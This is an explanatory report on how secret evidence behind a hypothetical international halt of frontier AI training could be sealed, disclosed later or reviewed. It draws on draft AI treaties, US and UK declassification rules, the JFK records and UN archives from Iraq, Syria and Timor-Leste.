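# Delayed disclosure and later review of secret evidence behind international AI halts

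## What would be secret when an AI halt rests on undisclosed evidence, and what could be opened later?

An international AI halt is a binding order to stop or suspend the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. No international body has the power to order one, and none has ever been ordered. Researchers have drafted treaties that would create this power. The halt would usually be triggered by a finding, such as that a model has a dangerous capability. The evidence for that finding might be impossible to publish because it came from a spy, contained a company's training methods, or amounted to working instructions for an attack. States and companies would then have to stop very expensive work on the word of officials, without seeing the evidence.

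Governments and international organisations have long made decisions based on secret evidence, and they have tended to address the secrecy afterwards. Delayed disclosure means publishing evidence some time after the decision that rested on it. In a later review, independent reviewers examine whether the evidence justified the decision, and they may see material that the public does not. It is an open question whether either can make up for the original secrecy. There is no AI halt to study, so any answer has to come from draft agreements, what AI developers and governments have so far withheld and released, and precedents in other fields.

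### An invented halt

The following case is invented. A treaty has created an international agency that can test AI models during training. Its evaluators test an unfinished model at one company, and the model finds and exploits a chain of previously unknown flaws in the control software of electricity grids, almost without human help. The same week, a member state's intelligence service gives the agency intercepted messages suggesting that a developer in another country is a few weeks from the same result. The agency's council meets in closed session and orders every member state to stop all training above a certain size for six months.

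The agency then publishes a one-page summary with the date of the evaluation, the finding that a model crossed the treaty's limit for autonomous cyberattack, and the day the halt will end. It leaves out the company, the model, the design of the test, the flaws and the intercept.

### Why the agency would withhold the rest

The intercept is kept secret to protect its source. If the second developer learned what the agency had read, it could work out which channel had leaked and close it, and a human informant might go to prison or worse. An agency of this kind would need such material. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect their proposed body to rely mainly on member states for key intelligence. They also note that states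 usually share it under originator control, which means that whoever supplied a secret must agree before anyone else releases it. This rule can keep the material even from oversight bodies. So the agency could not promise on its own authority to open the intercept in ten years, because that decision would stay with the service that made the intercept.

Keeping company secrets confidential protects a developer's commercial lead and its willingness to let evaluators in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a developer with access like that of an employee. They see, sometimes by accident, training pipelines, the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error, and the controls on the company's own AI agents. Sharing board minutes or incident reports also carries a legal risk, because a court may then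 be able to compel their disclosure.

The grid attack is hazardous evidence, meaning evidence whose publication would help someone cause harm. Withholding it protects people outside the dispute between the agency and the developer. A working attack proves the capability better than any description, so the most persuasive exhibit here is also the most dangerous. A developer can announce that a weakness exists without revealing the method.

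These reasons for secrecy last for different lengths of time. An informant may need protection for life. The flaws in the grid software stop mattering once operators everywhere have installed the fix, which could take weeks or, for old equipment, many years. Company secrets would normally lose their value quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year, so a two-year-old training method should be worth little to a rival. A long halt could slow that loss of value, because rivals' progress would have stopped too. MIRI's drafts also forbid anyone to publish prohibited research, which can include ways of making training much cheaper. If the file behind a halt contained such a method, opening it could itself breach the treaty.

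Much of the file would be secret for more than one reason. A transcript of the grid test might show the attack, the model's abilities and something of how the company built the model, so only part of the transcript could be released once the flaws were fixed.

### Forms of later openness

Under fixed-term sealing, the agency closes the record for a set number of years, say ten, and then either opens it or reviews it for opening. The term expires without anyone having to reopen the argument about the halt. But a single term works badly for a file that contains different kinds of secrets, because ten years is far too long for a repaired software flaw and perhaps too short to protect a living informant.

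Evidence can be opened when an event removes the reason for keeping it secret. The relevant part of the file is released once the grid operators install the fix, the company retires the model, or the halt ends. This timing fits the reasons for secrecy better, but someone has to certify that the event has happened. If the agency does this itself, it may long delay the release of an embarrassing file.

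A later review can cover material that neither of these would release. Reviewers with security clearances read the file, including the intercept if its owner consents. They then publish a report on whether the evidence justified the six-month halt, without disclosing the attack.

The agency could also publish a cryptographic commitment on the day of the halt. This is a short code that does not reveal the evidence file but lets reviewers check later that the file existed that day and has not changed since. The agency could not then secretly improve its evidence before the reviewers arrived. The commitment cannot show that the file was complete or that its contents were true.

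An agency could combine all of these. It might publish a commitment on the first day, release the technical findings after the fix, give reviewers the whole file within a year, and keep the intercept sealed for decades.

### Opening the evidence and judging it

An agency that promises to be open later might release the test and its results, which would let an outside engineer with access to a comparable model repeat the work and possibly disagree. Or it might release only a reviewer's conclusion that the halt was reasonable, and the engineer could then only decide whether to believe the reviewer. The one-page summary in the invented case is a judgement by the body that decided on the halt. A later review would add a second judgement, by people with less reason to defend that decision.

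The difference matters more for AI than it might elsewhere because tests of dangerous capabilities are hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which reviews treaty proposals and ends with its own, notes that changing the prompts in an evaluation can significantly alter a model's score. It also reports the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Someone judging whether the invented halt was sound would therefore want to know how realistic the simulated grid was and how much help the model had, but the summary "a model crossed the limit" leaves out both.

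AI companies already publish judgements and summaries in place of evidence. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises key information about evaluations "not including sensitive details", with summaries of the company's capability reports. Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of disclosure for outside assessments: no information, a statement that a review occurred, a summary report, and a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least quarterly, with the supporting evidence and the main uncertainties. The developer would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. They would also indicate whether any redactions were material to the conclusions.

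That last requirement would work well for a halt, because a reader who cannot see the missing pages would at least learn whether the conclusion depends on them. It would be harder to apply to the intercept. Charnock and colleagues have in mind a company with a limited right to cut material, whereas an intelligence service under originator control can refuse release altogether and need not give a reason that satisfies the reviewers.

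### What draft agreements provide

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is one of two versions of MIRI's treaty and is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and have a new International Superintelligence Agency monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. If monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency could pause a run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe to continue. An order to pause a class of runs is the draft's closest equivalent to the invented halt.

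Under Article XIII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty, officials from member states may learn which tests the agency conducts, and the agency may give a summary of the results. Its head, the Director-General, may share detailed information with member states or the public after judging that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI. The article permits these disclosures but does not require them. The Director-General's condition fits a warning about a current danger better than an admission of error, because evidence that a past halt was unnecessary would not obviously reduce the chance of extinction, unless one argues that candour keeps states inside the treaty.

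Article IV is stricter about secrecy. The agency must not share information about declared training runs unless it finds that a run violated the treaty. If it does, it must give every member state enough information to determine whether a violation occurred. But a developer that declares its run, stays under the limit and ends up with an alarming model has violated nothing. The duty to share evidence therefore does not apply when the agency stops a lawful run because of what the model can do, which is where the agency's judgement is most open to dispute.

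MIRI's proposed treaty does provide for a form of delayed publication and later review, but for a different purpose. Article XII allows member states to take "Protective Actions" against forbidden AI projects, up to and including military strikes. The acting state must issue a public statement at the start or "as soon as security permits". The agency's 15-member Executive Council must then review each action and report to the full membership, and it can take measures if it finds that the action was unnecessary or disproportionate. The public statement must give the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but it need not disclose the intelligence behind the action.

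The draft treaty does not require the evidence behind a pause order to be disclosed later, or past pause orders to be reviewed. A pause lasts until the agency decides otherwise, whereas emergency changes to the treaty's technical thresholds lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. A member state can raise concerns about how others are implementing the treaty, and the Council can respond with closed technical sessions. A determined government might use that procedure to get a halt examined, although its wording mostly concerns complaints by one state against another. A conference also reviews the operation of the treaty as a whole every three years.

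The paper by Scher and colleagues keeps most of these provisions but changes who can see the secret information. Its Executive Council consists at first of the United States and China, and the technical body must pass everything it receives or generates to both, unfiltered. Other states get sensitive information when the Council picks them to join a discussion. The two Council members could therefore read the file in the invented case from the first day, while most other governments might know little more than the public. A third country's intelligence service might be reluctant to give the body anything, since the United States and China would both see it.

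Scher and colleagues acknowledge an "inherent tension" between the Director-General's power to inform the public and the body's duty to protect secrets. They answer that a similar confidentiality rule has not stopped the International Atomic Energy Agency from publishing regular, detailed reports. This reasonably answers the fear that the body would publish nothing, but it leaves open whether the body would ever publish the evidence for a contested order. The paper's articles on training, information-sharing, disputes and reviews do not require it to.

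Scholefield and colleagues propose a simpler treaty. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would audit every model above a computing threshold. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The paper reports the view that public auditors with security clearances should run the most sensitive tests, so the proposal allows for secret material. It adds that the institutes would probably have to accept one another's results, because some could test only the models developed in their own jurisdiction. A government might then have to enforce a pause based on a foreign test that its own experts could not run. The proposal does not specify whether findings would be secret or public, and it includes no duty to disclose them later and no review of past findings.

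Work on how such agreements should end leaves the same gap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke acknowledges that it may be hard to produce evidence that all signatories trust, but treats this as a problem for deciding whether the world has become safe enough to resume. The recommended terms do not require anyone to review the evidence on which the restrictions were originally based.

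These omissions are weak evidence of what the drafters would want. MIRI's draft calls itself illustrative, says its drafters are not versed in international law, and leaves most of the detail to unwritten annexes. An annex could add a disclosure date or a panel of reviewers. In the web version, the annex would also need an exception to Article IV, which bars the agency from sharing information about a lawful run, with no time limit.

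## Do national rules that open secret records after a fixed time deliver what they promise?

National governments have used fixed disclosure dates, like the one an annex might set, for decades. The United States and Britain both open secret records after a set number of years, with exceptions. In some years, American agencies alone have declassified tens of millions of pages. These rules work much less well for the kinds of material an AI halt would probably be based on, such as informants' reports, secrets shared by foreign governments and details of weapons methods.

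### The American rules

American secrecy rules come mostly from the president, with Congress playing a small part. The main ones are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official who first makes information secret must set a date or event for the secrecy to end. If the official can't identify an earlier date, the term must be ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The identities of informants and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can have longer terms from the start.

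Officials chose terms of ten years or less in 70% of these first decisions in fiscal 2011, according to the official figures in infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). But most new secret documents repeat information that is already classified, a practice known as derivative classification. For fiscal 2016, infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017) lists 39,240 first decisions and 55.2 million derivative ones. A derivative document takes its date from its source, and an author who draws on several sources has to use the latest date among them. A report that combined a software flaw classified for a short term with an intelligence source classified for a longer one would therefore stay closed for the longer term.

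A second rule automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value on 31 December of the 25th year, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agencies can lawfully destroy records without such value much sooner. An agency can exempt information in nine categories, which include human sources, codes, current war plans and weapons of mass destruction. Most exemptions end at 50 years, but informants' identities and key weapons designs can stay secret longer, as can other information in extraordinary cases. At 75 years, the agency needs further approval to keep anything closed. The Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives (ISOO 2026) lists the exemptions agencies hold at 25, 50 and 75 years.

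The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel approves those exemptions. It also hears appeals from the public. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular secret record, and if the agency refuses or doesn't answer in time, they can eventually appeal to the panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House, and the CIA can add a voting member when its own information is at issue. Most of the people who rule on a secret are therefore colleagues of those who keep it. But their rulings bind every agency, and only the president can overturn them. President Bush gave the intelligence agencies a veto over the panel in 2003. The 2009 order removed it, which the Federation of American Scientists counted among the order's main gains.

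The order was still in force in late summer 2026. On 17 August, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) signed new appeal procedures under it, which ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) explains. ISOO's posts up to early September announce no replacement for the order. The White House began to overhaul the secrecy rules in June 2022, but ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) records that the work produced no new policies.

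The Yale law professor Oona Hathaway argues in *Secrecy's End* (2021) that exemptions have defeated the automatic 25-year rule. She cites the director of the oversight office in 1996, who told a Defense Department panel that old information stayed secret for only two or three reasons, essentially foreign government information and intelligence sources or methods. Agencies had won exemptions for whole series of files, and the director called the result "enforced systematic review" because officials still had to read the records, now by a deadline. Later presidents kept the 25-year date but added ways around it. The archival scholar James David (2013) counts three grounds for further delay in the original 1995 order and four more from 2003, all of which survived in some form in 2009.

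These exemptions would cover the intercept in the hypothetical halt. One covers intelligence methods still in use and relationships with foreign intelligence services. Another covers information whose release would breach a treaty that does not permit automatic or unilateral declassification. If a government promised to open its halt records after 25 years and then signed an agreement to keep the international agency's evidence confidential, its promise might no longer apply.

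### The British rule

Britain's period is shorter. Parliament set it at 50 years in 1958, cut it to 30 in 1967 and to 20 in 2010. Starting in 2013, departments moved to the 20-year rule by handling two years' worth of files each year for about a decade.

The British deadline is for moving a file to the National Archives. A department can keep the file longer if it needs it for administrative purposes or has some other "special reason". A minister must approve the delay, on the advice of a council that includes people from outside government. Many security and intelligence records have a standing approval, so departments don't have to justify keeping each file. A file that reaches the archives can still be closed to readers under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, for example to protect national security, foreign relations or someone's safety.

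The American rule sets a later date than the British one but is stronger on paper, because if officials do nothing, an American record opens while a British file stays in the department.

### How much agencies review and release

American agencies reviewed 64.6 million pages and declassified 27.8 million in fiscal 2014, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President FY2014* (2015). Two years later they reviewed 102.2 million and declassified 43.9 million. In both years the share declassified was 43%, so more than half the pages stayed secret after review.

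Requests for particular records did better. In fiscal 2014 agencies reviewed about 597,000 pages in response to such requests, releasing 62% in full and 32% in part, and withholding 6% entirely. The two figures are not directly comparable, because requesters may choose records that they expect to get. Still, when outsiders prompted a review, agencies found that much of what they had kept closed was harmless.

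In fiscal 2024 the appeals panel examined 436 pages that agencies had refused to release, and opened 140 in full and 258 in part. It released all of one set of documents, on American involvement in Laos in 1961, that had been entirely secret. That is a high rate of reversal, but the panel decided only 14 appeals that year. It closed another 44 on administrative grounds and received 34 new ones, so the queue of about 1,200 shrank by only 24. At that pace the panel would need about fifty years to clear it. In August 2026 the queue still held more than 1,200 appeals, over half of them there because an agency had missed its deadline to answer. The new procedures let the panel send such cases back to the agencies and encourage it to settle many appeals at once by ruling on a whole category of information, but it is too early to see results.

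The National Archives had a far larger queue of its own. The 2009 order created a National Declassification Center to clear it by the end of 2013. infoDOCKET's *New from NARA National Declassification Center Issues Seventh Report* (2013) describes quality checks on 278 million pages, when 79 million remained and the deadline was a few months away. The centre has since worked through smaller batches. It released 304,179 pages from January to March 2025, according to the National Declassification Center's *New Records Released 2025 Second Quarter Release List* (2025), and 664,527 in the next three months, according to the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* (2025). "Released" means only that a researcher may ask to see the records.

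Nobody knows how fast new secrets are joining the queue for declassification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) says the last government-wide count covers 2017, when officials made 49 million derivative classification decisions. The oversight office stopped publishing the number because the agencies' data were so poor. Electronic networks make copying and quoting secrets almost effortless, so the real volume has probably grown. Agencies reported the equivalent of only 1,384 full-time declassification workers in fiscal 2024. Of these, 390 worked on automatic declassification, fewer than the 539 who handled freedom of information requests.

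### The Kennedy records

The fullest test of a promise to open secret records by a set date involves the records on President John F. Kennedy's assassination in 1963. A commission under Chief Justice Earl Warren found no evidence that the gunman, Lee Harvey Oswald, was part of a conspiracy, but many Americans did not believe this finding. Oliver Stone's film *JFK* revived their doubts in 1991. Brandon recounts in *Populist Transparency* that a bill to open the records reached the Senate seven months after the film's release and became law in October 1992.

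The 1992 US law on the Kennedy assassination records was much stricter than the general rules. It required agencies to send their assassination records to a single collection at the National Archives, and it created an independent board to review any records they wanted to withhold. All the records had to be public by October 2017 unless the president certified that a release would cause identifiable harm serious enough to outweigh the public interest in disclosure.

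Donald Trump released about 2,800 records around the 1992 law's deadline, held others back and set a new date in 2021. Joe Biden then postponed the remainder again. The December 2022 release came with "transparency plans", which the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of JFK Releases 2025* describes. Under these plans, the agencies tied the release of the remaining secrets to events, such as the death of a person named in a document, so there was no longer a final date for releasing everything. CBS News' *Trump says he will release more JFK assassination files* (2025) reported that 97% of roughly five million pages were public by then. This was a large success for the law, although about 150,000 pages were still not public five years after the deadline.

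In January 2025 Trump ordered the declassification of the remaining JFK assassination records. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Current Status of the JFK Records Collection*, every record in the collection that agencies had withheld as classified was public by 18 March. Mollman's *New JFK Assassination Report Released* (2026) counts 2,709 documents and nearly 100,000 pages released under the order. Most of these releases removed redactions from documents that were already public, and the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of JFK Releases 2026* counts only a handful of the documents as new.

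The House Oversight Committee's *Task Force on the Declassification of Federal Secrets Releases Report* (30 November 2026) concludes that the government has still not fully met the law's demand for disclosure. The outstanding material includes six items removed from a CIA file on a Dallas radio station owner. The task force also found that the National Archives could not locate over 300,000 working file folders. The CIA replied that it had complied fully. The task force's Republican chair praised the Trump administration lavishly, so the task force's verdict on earlier governments deserves some caution. But its claims about missing items are specific enough to check.

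The late releases changed the history somewhat. The CIA had gathered at least 180 pages on Oswald before the assassination, yet Richard Helms, a senior officer who later became its director, told the Warren Commission that its information was "probably minimal". The task force accuses Helms and two other officers of misleading earlier investigators, but it does not show that the CIA took part in the killing or knew of a plot. All three died long before 2025, so nobody could question them about the documents.

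One of them, George Joannides, had overseen a CIA-backed group of Cuban exiles that publicised Oswald's support for Fidel Castro. In the 1970s the CIA made Joannides its liaison to congressional investigators, who did not learn of this earlier work. In the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up Task Force Examines Newly Released JFK Files* (2025), Judge John Tunheim, who chaired the review board of the 1990s, says that the CIA misled the board about Joannides's file and that the board's staff saw what looked like an ordinary personnel file. The board had statutory backing and access to secret records, but it still depended on the CIA to tell it which files mattered.

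### Late volumes and missing files

A 1991 statute, which had less public anger behind it than the Kennedy law, requires the State Department to publish *Foreign Relations of the United States*, its record of American diplomacy, within 30 years of the events. The department acknowledges in its *Report to Congress on The Foreign Relations of the United States* (2026) that it is missing this deadline. Other agencies were reviewing 46 volumes for secrets in 2025, and 25 of those had been in review for five years or more, although the law allows 120 days. That year the department published two complete volumes and three chapters of a third, on Western Europe under President Carter.

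The department attributes the delays mostly to reviewers at other agencies, who put freedom of information requests and special projects first. In 2016 the process for officially acknowledging old covert operations more or less stopped, and so did work on volumes covering several presidencies. A new White House procedure in 2025 led to the acknowledgment of seven operations. Agencies have also refused to release nuclear information that meets the criteria for declassification, some of it about obsolete technology. The department has begun to publish single chapters as they are cleared, so that one disputed document doesn't hold up a whole volume.

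Even an official inquiry can be unable to get its own evidence released. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) asks for the release of two sets of records from the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001: a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence agencies told the president about al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks, and seventeen interview transcripts, including those with the president and vice president. The commission wanted these records opened, but the agencies have kept them closed for more than two decades.

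Unlike in the earlier cases, outsiders did not know even roughly what they were waiting for with Britain's colonial files. As colonies approached independence, British officials sorted their papers and sent the sensitive ones to London. In 1961 the Colonial Office instructed them not to hand over anything that might embarrass the government or expose informants. They burned many files, and some guidance allowed them to sink papers at sea in weighted crates. The surviving files went into government storage, eventually at Hanslope Park in Buckinghamshire, and stayed for decades outside the system that should have opened them after 30 years.

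A lawsuit brought Britain's withheld colonial files to light. Elderly Kenyans sued the British government over torture in detention camps during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s, and historians helping them pressed for papers they believed must exist. In 2011 the Foreign Office admitted it held about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies. It sent most of them to the National Archives over the next two years, and in 2013 the government expressed regret and paid about £20 million to more than 5,000 claimants. Disclosure half a century after the events can therefore still matter to living people, but in this case it took a lawsuit to produce it, and nobody can say how much the burned files would have changed what is known about the events.

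### Would a shorter limit work better?

Hathaway proposes declassifying everything automatically after ten years. The only fixed exceptions would be nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act and the identities of living informants. An agency that feared real harm from releasing anything else would have to ask an independent board for more time. The board would include historians, journalists and civil rights advocates as well as former officials. It could extend secrecy for a document or for a whole method of collecting intelligence, and would have to reconsider extensions periodically.

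Hathaway's rule would shift the work of opening records from historians, who now have to request a record, wait and appeal, to agencies. Because the agency would have to act, it would have a reason to pay for enough reviewers. The argument for ten years is that most secrets will have lost their strategic value by then, and the president under whom officials created the record will have left office.

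Hathaway expects some readers to find ten years too short and others too long, and gives most attention to the objection that foreign officials might stop talking frankly if their words came out in a decade. Hathaway replies that this is usually a diplomatic concern rather than a security one, and that declassifying a record does not oblige anyone to publish it, so Congress could protect sensitive conversations through an exemption in the freedom of information law. This reply is reasonable for an ambassador's embarrassing remarks but less convincing for an intercept under originator control, because the service that supplied it could stop sharing material.

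Hathaway's own evidence raises a harder objection to a ten-year rule. The oversight director who complained in 1996 about the exemptions to the 25-year rule also thought that a 40-year rule could have had narrower ones. The earlier the date, the more secrets are still sensitive when it arrives, and the harder agencies will fight for exceptions. A ten-year rule would send the board an enormous number of requests, which could overwhelm it, as has happened to the existing appeals panel. If records stay secret while requests are pending, agencies gain from every delay. If the records open, agencies have to make their case in time, but an overworked board might let something truly dangerous out. That risk is serious for hazardous evidence about AI, since a method for a biological or computer attack would fall under neither of the two fixed exceptions.

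The Knight First Amendment Institute's proposals from September 2026 keep the 25-year date but change how records are declassified. They would have Congress define in law what counts as damage to national security, make each agency spend a sum equal to 10% of its secrecy costs on declassification, and double the budget of the National Archives. They would also let the archives declassify other agencies' 25-year-old records without asking those agencies. The archives must now refer a file to the agency that wrote it, which may refer parts of it to several others, and each does its own review. The *Foreign Relations* delays suggest that this referral chain is a bigger obstacle than the choice of date. A halt file would probably go through a longer chain than most, because several governments and at least one company would have contributed to it.

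### What machines have done so far

Hathaway also hoped that software would take over much of the reading, and by 2026 it had done so in a few places. The State Department began using AI to review its old diplomatic cables in 2022 because there were too many for people to read. It made its first release from this process in late 2023 and had processed 450,000 cables by June 2024. It then began testing a tool that matches freedom of information requests against other records. Such a tool could also help with *Foreign Relations*, where reviewers spend much of their time checking what the government has already released.

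Other agencies are at an earlier stage. During 2025 the CIA showed the Public Interest Declassification Board several tools for speeding up its release work, and a research laboratory that works with the Defense Department was testing models on real records. In its annual report, the board gives no error rates for any of this work and still describes it as pilots. AI models have improved so much since 2022 that reading the records should soon stop being the main constraint, at least for digital records, though many old records are still on paper.

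Faster reading would shorten the queues, but it would do little when an agency has read a document and refuses to release it. A system trained on past human decisions may learn the reviewers' caution, including their habit of withholding records that an appeals panel later releases.

### How a disclosure date fails

A treaty that promised to open the file on a halt after ten years could run into all of these problems, and some would be harder to notice than others. Outsiders can usually see that an exemption keeps some category of record closed, and argue about it. The same is true of a postponement, which at least requires someone's signature. In the Kennedy case, each president who postponed the release had to answer for it in public, which kept up the pressure until 2025. However, the power to delay tends to come with the power to release selectively. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever'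 he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the president gave one official that freedom.

A backlog is harder to challenge than a decision to withhold a file, because nobody has to decide anything. The release date passes while the file sits in a queue, and each agency can truthfully say that it is waiting for another. The wording of the rule matters because, under most present practice, a file stays secret when the deadline is missed. If the rule instead opened the file at that point, an agency could not keep it secret by delaying.

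Concealment and destruction are worse, because a fixed release date only works for a file that someone knows about and has kept. Kenya's historians had to infer that papers were missing, and the Kennedy board saw a file without learning what was important in it. An international agency could reduce the danger by listing the contents of the halt file on the day of the order, publishing a cryptographic commitment to it and leaving copies with several governments that distrust one another. The file would then be hard to lose without anyone noticing, though officials could still have left things out of it.

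## How have international bodies sealed and opened the evidence behind their decisions?

No national archives law requires an international agency to open its files, so the agency has to write its own rules. The United Nations has done this several times for bodies that worked with secret evidence. It has usually sealed the most sensitive files for decades and put off deciding whether to open them until the seal expires. By contrast, within two years of the World Health Organization's disputed 2009 declaration of a flu pandemic, an outside committee had read the agency's internal papers and reported on whether the decision was sound.

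### The archive of the Iraq weapons inspectors

The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) checked whether Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Security Council created it in December 1999 to replace an earlier inspection body, UNSCOM. Its inspectors worked in Iraq from late 2002 until March 2003, when the UN withdrew them just before the American-led invasion. The Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in June 2007, and the commission closed on 29 February 2008, leaving more than 1,200 boxes of records.

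The boxes hold much the same mixture as the file in the invented AI halt. *Update Report No. 10*, from the research organisation Security Council Report, lists Iraq's weapons declarations, procurement papers, inspection reports, intelligence and overhead images from member states, and the names of people, companies and countries that had supplied Iraq's weapons programmes. These secrets were hard to separate from one another and from harmless material. The commission's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said in the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC* that most of the documents were "sprinkled in some way" with information useful to weapons programmes.

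The UN Security Council set out its terms for the archive in *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007). It suggested closing "confidential" information for 30 years and "strictly confidential" information for 60. The UN proposed to count both periods from 1 March 2008, the day after the commission closed. Once a period ends, the Secretary-General reviews the files every five years and consults any state that supplied information in confidence. The Secretary-General may then recommend release to the Council under a non-objection procedure, so the release goes ahead unless a Council member objects.

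Under these terms, no confidential or strictly confidential file has a guaranteed opening date. The confidential files become eligible for review on 1 March 2038, and the strictly confidential files on 1 March 2068. If the Secretary-General recommends nothing, or a Council member objects, the files stay closed until at least the next review. An official who was 40 at the time of the invasion would be 75 in 2038 and 105 in 2068. Some of the papers are much older than the seal, because UNMOVIC inherited the files of UNSCOM, which began work in 1991. A strictly confidential paper from that year will be 77 years old when it first becomes eligible for review.

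A state that supplied a secret has only a right to be consulted, which is weaker than originator control. But the United States and Britain, which invaded Iraq and had given the inspectors intelligence, are permanent members of the Security Council, as are Russia, China and France. Unless the Council's membership changes, each of the five will still be able to block a release in 2038, whether the document would expose an informant or only embarrass a government. A smaller country that supplied information will have this power only if it holds an elected seat that year.

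Sixty years may be reasonable for some of the contents. Instructions for making a nerve agent will probably be as dangerous in 2068 as they were in 2003, and the UN can use its five-yearly reviews to keep them closed after that. Sixty years seems harder to justify for the names of companies that sold Iraq equipment in the 1980s, since most of the people involved will have retired or died long before the first review. The Council's two periods depend only on how sensitive a document is, regardless of why it is secret.

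The Council also supported earlier access, case by case, for member states and for organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. It proposed that a committee of three advise on each request, again subject to objection by any Council member. In the final report on the closure, in June 2008, the Secretary-General planned a standing committee of senior officials from the UN's disarmament, legal and political offices. The rules for the archive followed on 1 August 2009 and were still in force at the end of 2016, according to the United Nations' *Index to administrative issuances* (2017).

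No public record of requests or decisions is readily available, so it is hard to tell whether any government has used this route. The Council's letter offered historians and journalists nothing comparable. Outsiders would also struggle to find out what is in the boxes. UN Archives' *Archives of Field Missions* offers guides to the records of dozens of missions and commissions, including some that the Security Council created, but lists neither UNMOVIC nor UNSCOM. A catalogue may exist elsewhere, but without one, nobody outside the UN could check in 2038 that the boxes still contain what they did in 2008.

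The Council's own oversight was fairly loose. It asked for monthly updates on the closure, but the Secretary-General did not provide them, according to Security Council Report.

### What the inspectors published

In June 2006, UNMOVIC released a summary of its "compendium", a history of the inspections and of Iraq's weapons that runs to more than 1,000 pages and covers the inspectors' successes and mistakes. It published the full version a year later, after removing information that could help other countries' weapons programmes. It could produce such a detailed public history within a few years even though most of its documents contained proliferation secrets, but readers had to trust it about what it had removed.

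The compendium did not settle what the Council should say about Iraq's weapons. The United States and Britain wanted the Council to rely on the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that had searched the country after the invasion. The group had concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and had not restarted its programmes. Outsiders had some reason to believe this finding, because it badly damaged the two governments' case for the war. Russia still doubted the group's report because UNMOVIC could not see the material behind it, and would have preferred a final report from UNMOVIC. When the Council voted to end UNMOVIC, Russia abstained and complained that the UN's own inspectors had never certified that Iraq was free of banned weapons.

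Russia had political reasons to be difficult, but its complaint would apply to an AI halt too. If the United States reviewed a halt that rested on American intelligence and published a frank report, China might still ask why the international agency's own staff could not read that intelligence. It helps if a reviewer is willing to embarrass their own government, but that may not substitute for letting people the other side trusts see the evidence.

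### Other sealed files, and the ordinary rule

The UN used the same periods for the files from an investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. From 2015 to 2017, a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigated who had carried out the attacks. It publicly blamed Syrian government forces for several and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, then the Syrian government's main ally, rejected the findings against the government and vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The United Nations' *Dossiers et archives du Mécanisme d’enquête conjoint* (2019), issued seventeen months after the team's work ended, closes its confidential material until November 2047 and its strictly confidential material until November 2077.

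This case is closer to an AI halt than the Iraqi one, because the investigators announced a conclusion with serious consequences while much of their evidence stayed secret. The rules for later access are also somewhat better. Member states and international organisations can ask for the files early. The UN's disarmament office must consider the request's purpose, the sensitivity of the information and its sources, people's safety, and whether releasing the material would help or harm a criminal investigation. The Secretary-General decides after consulting the state or the OPCW, whichever supplied the material. The Security Council cannot object at any stage, so Russia could not use its seat to stop the UN from sharing evidence against its ally. A Secretary-General might still be reluctant to overrule a state that supplied a secret, because that state could refuse to help the next investigation.

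These rules also let archivists destroy records that no longer have enough historical or other value, once the responsible office confirms in writing. But a later reviewer of a contested finding might want the discarded drafts and failed tests more than the polished report. The people who judge the value of those records would also work for the organisation under review.

A separate United Nations rule, *Records of the Serious Crimes Unit* (2006), covers a copy of criminal investigation files from Timor-Leste, where the unit had investigated the violence around the 1999 vote for independence. The UN keeps its copy in sealed containers as a backup to the originals. Before 5 April 2056, it can open the containers for outside use only if Timor-Leste asks or agrees in writing and the Secretary-General personally signs an authorisation, which is a strict form of originator control. Staff must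 log anyone who uses the files before that date. After that date, the containers must be opened and remain open, subject to the UN's ordinary archive rules, unless a Secretary-General has issued a new rule with a later date.

If officials took no action on either archive, the Timor-Leste copy would become available, much as American records do after 25 years, but the Iraqi files would stay closed.

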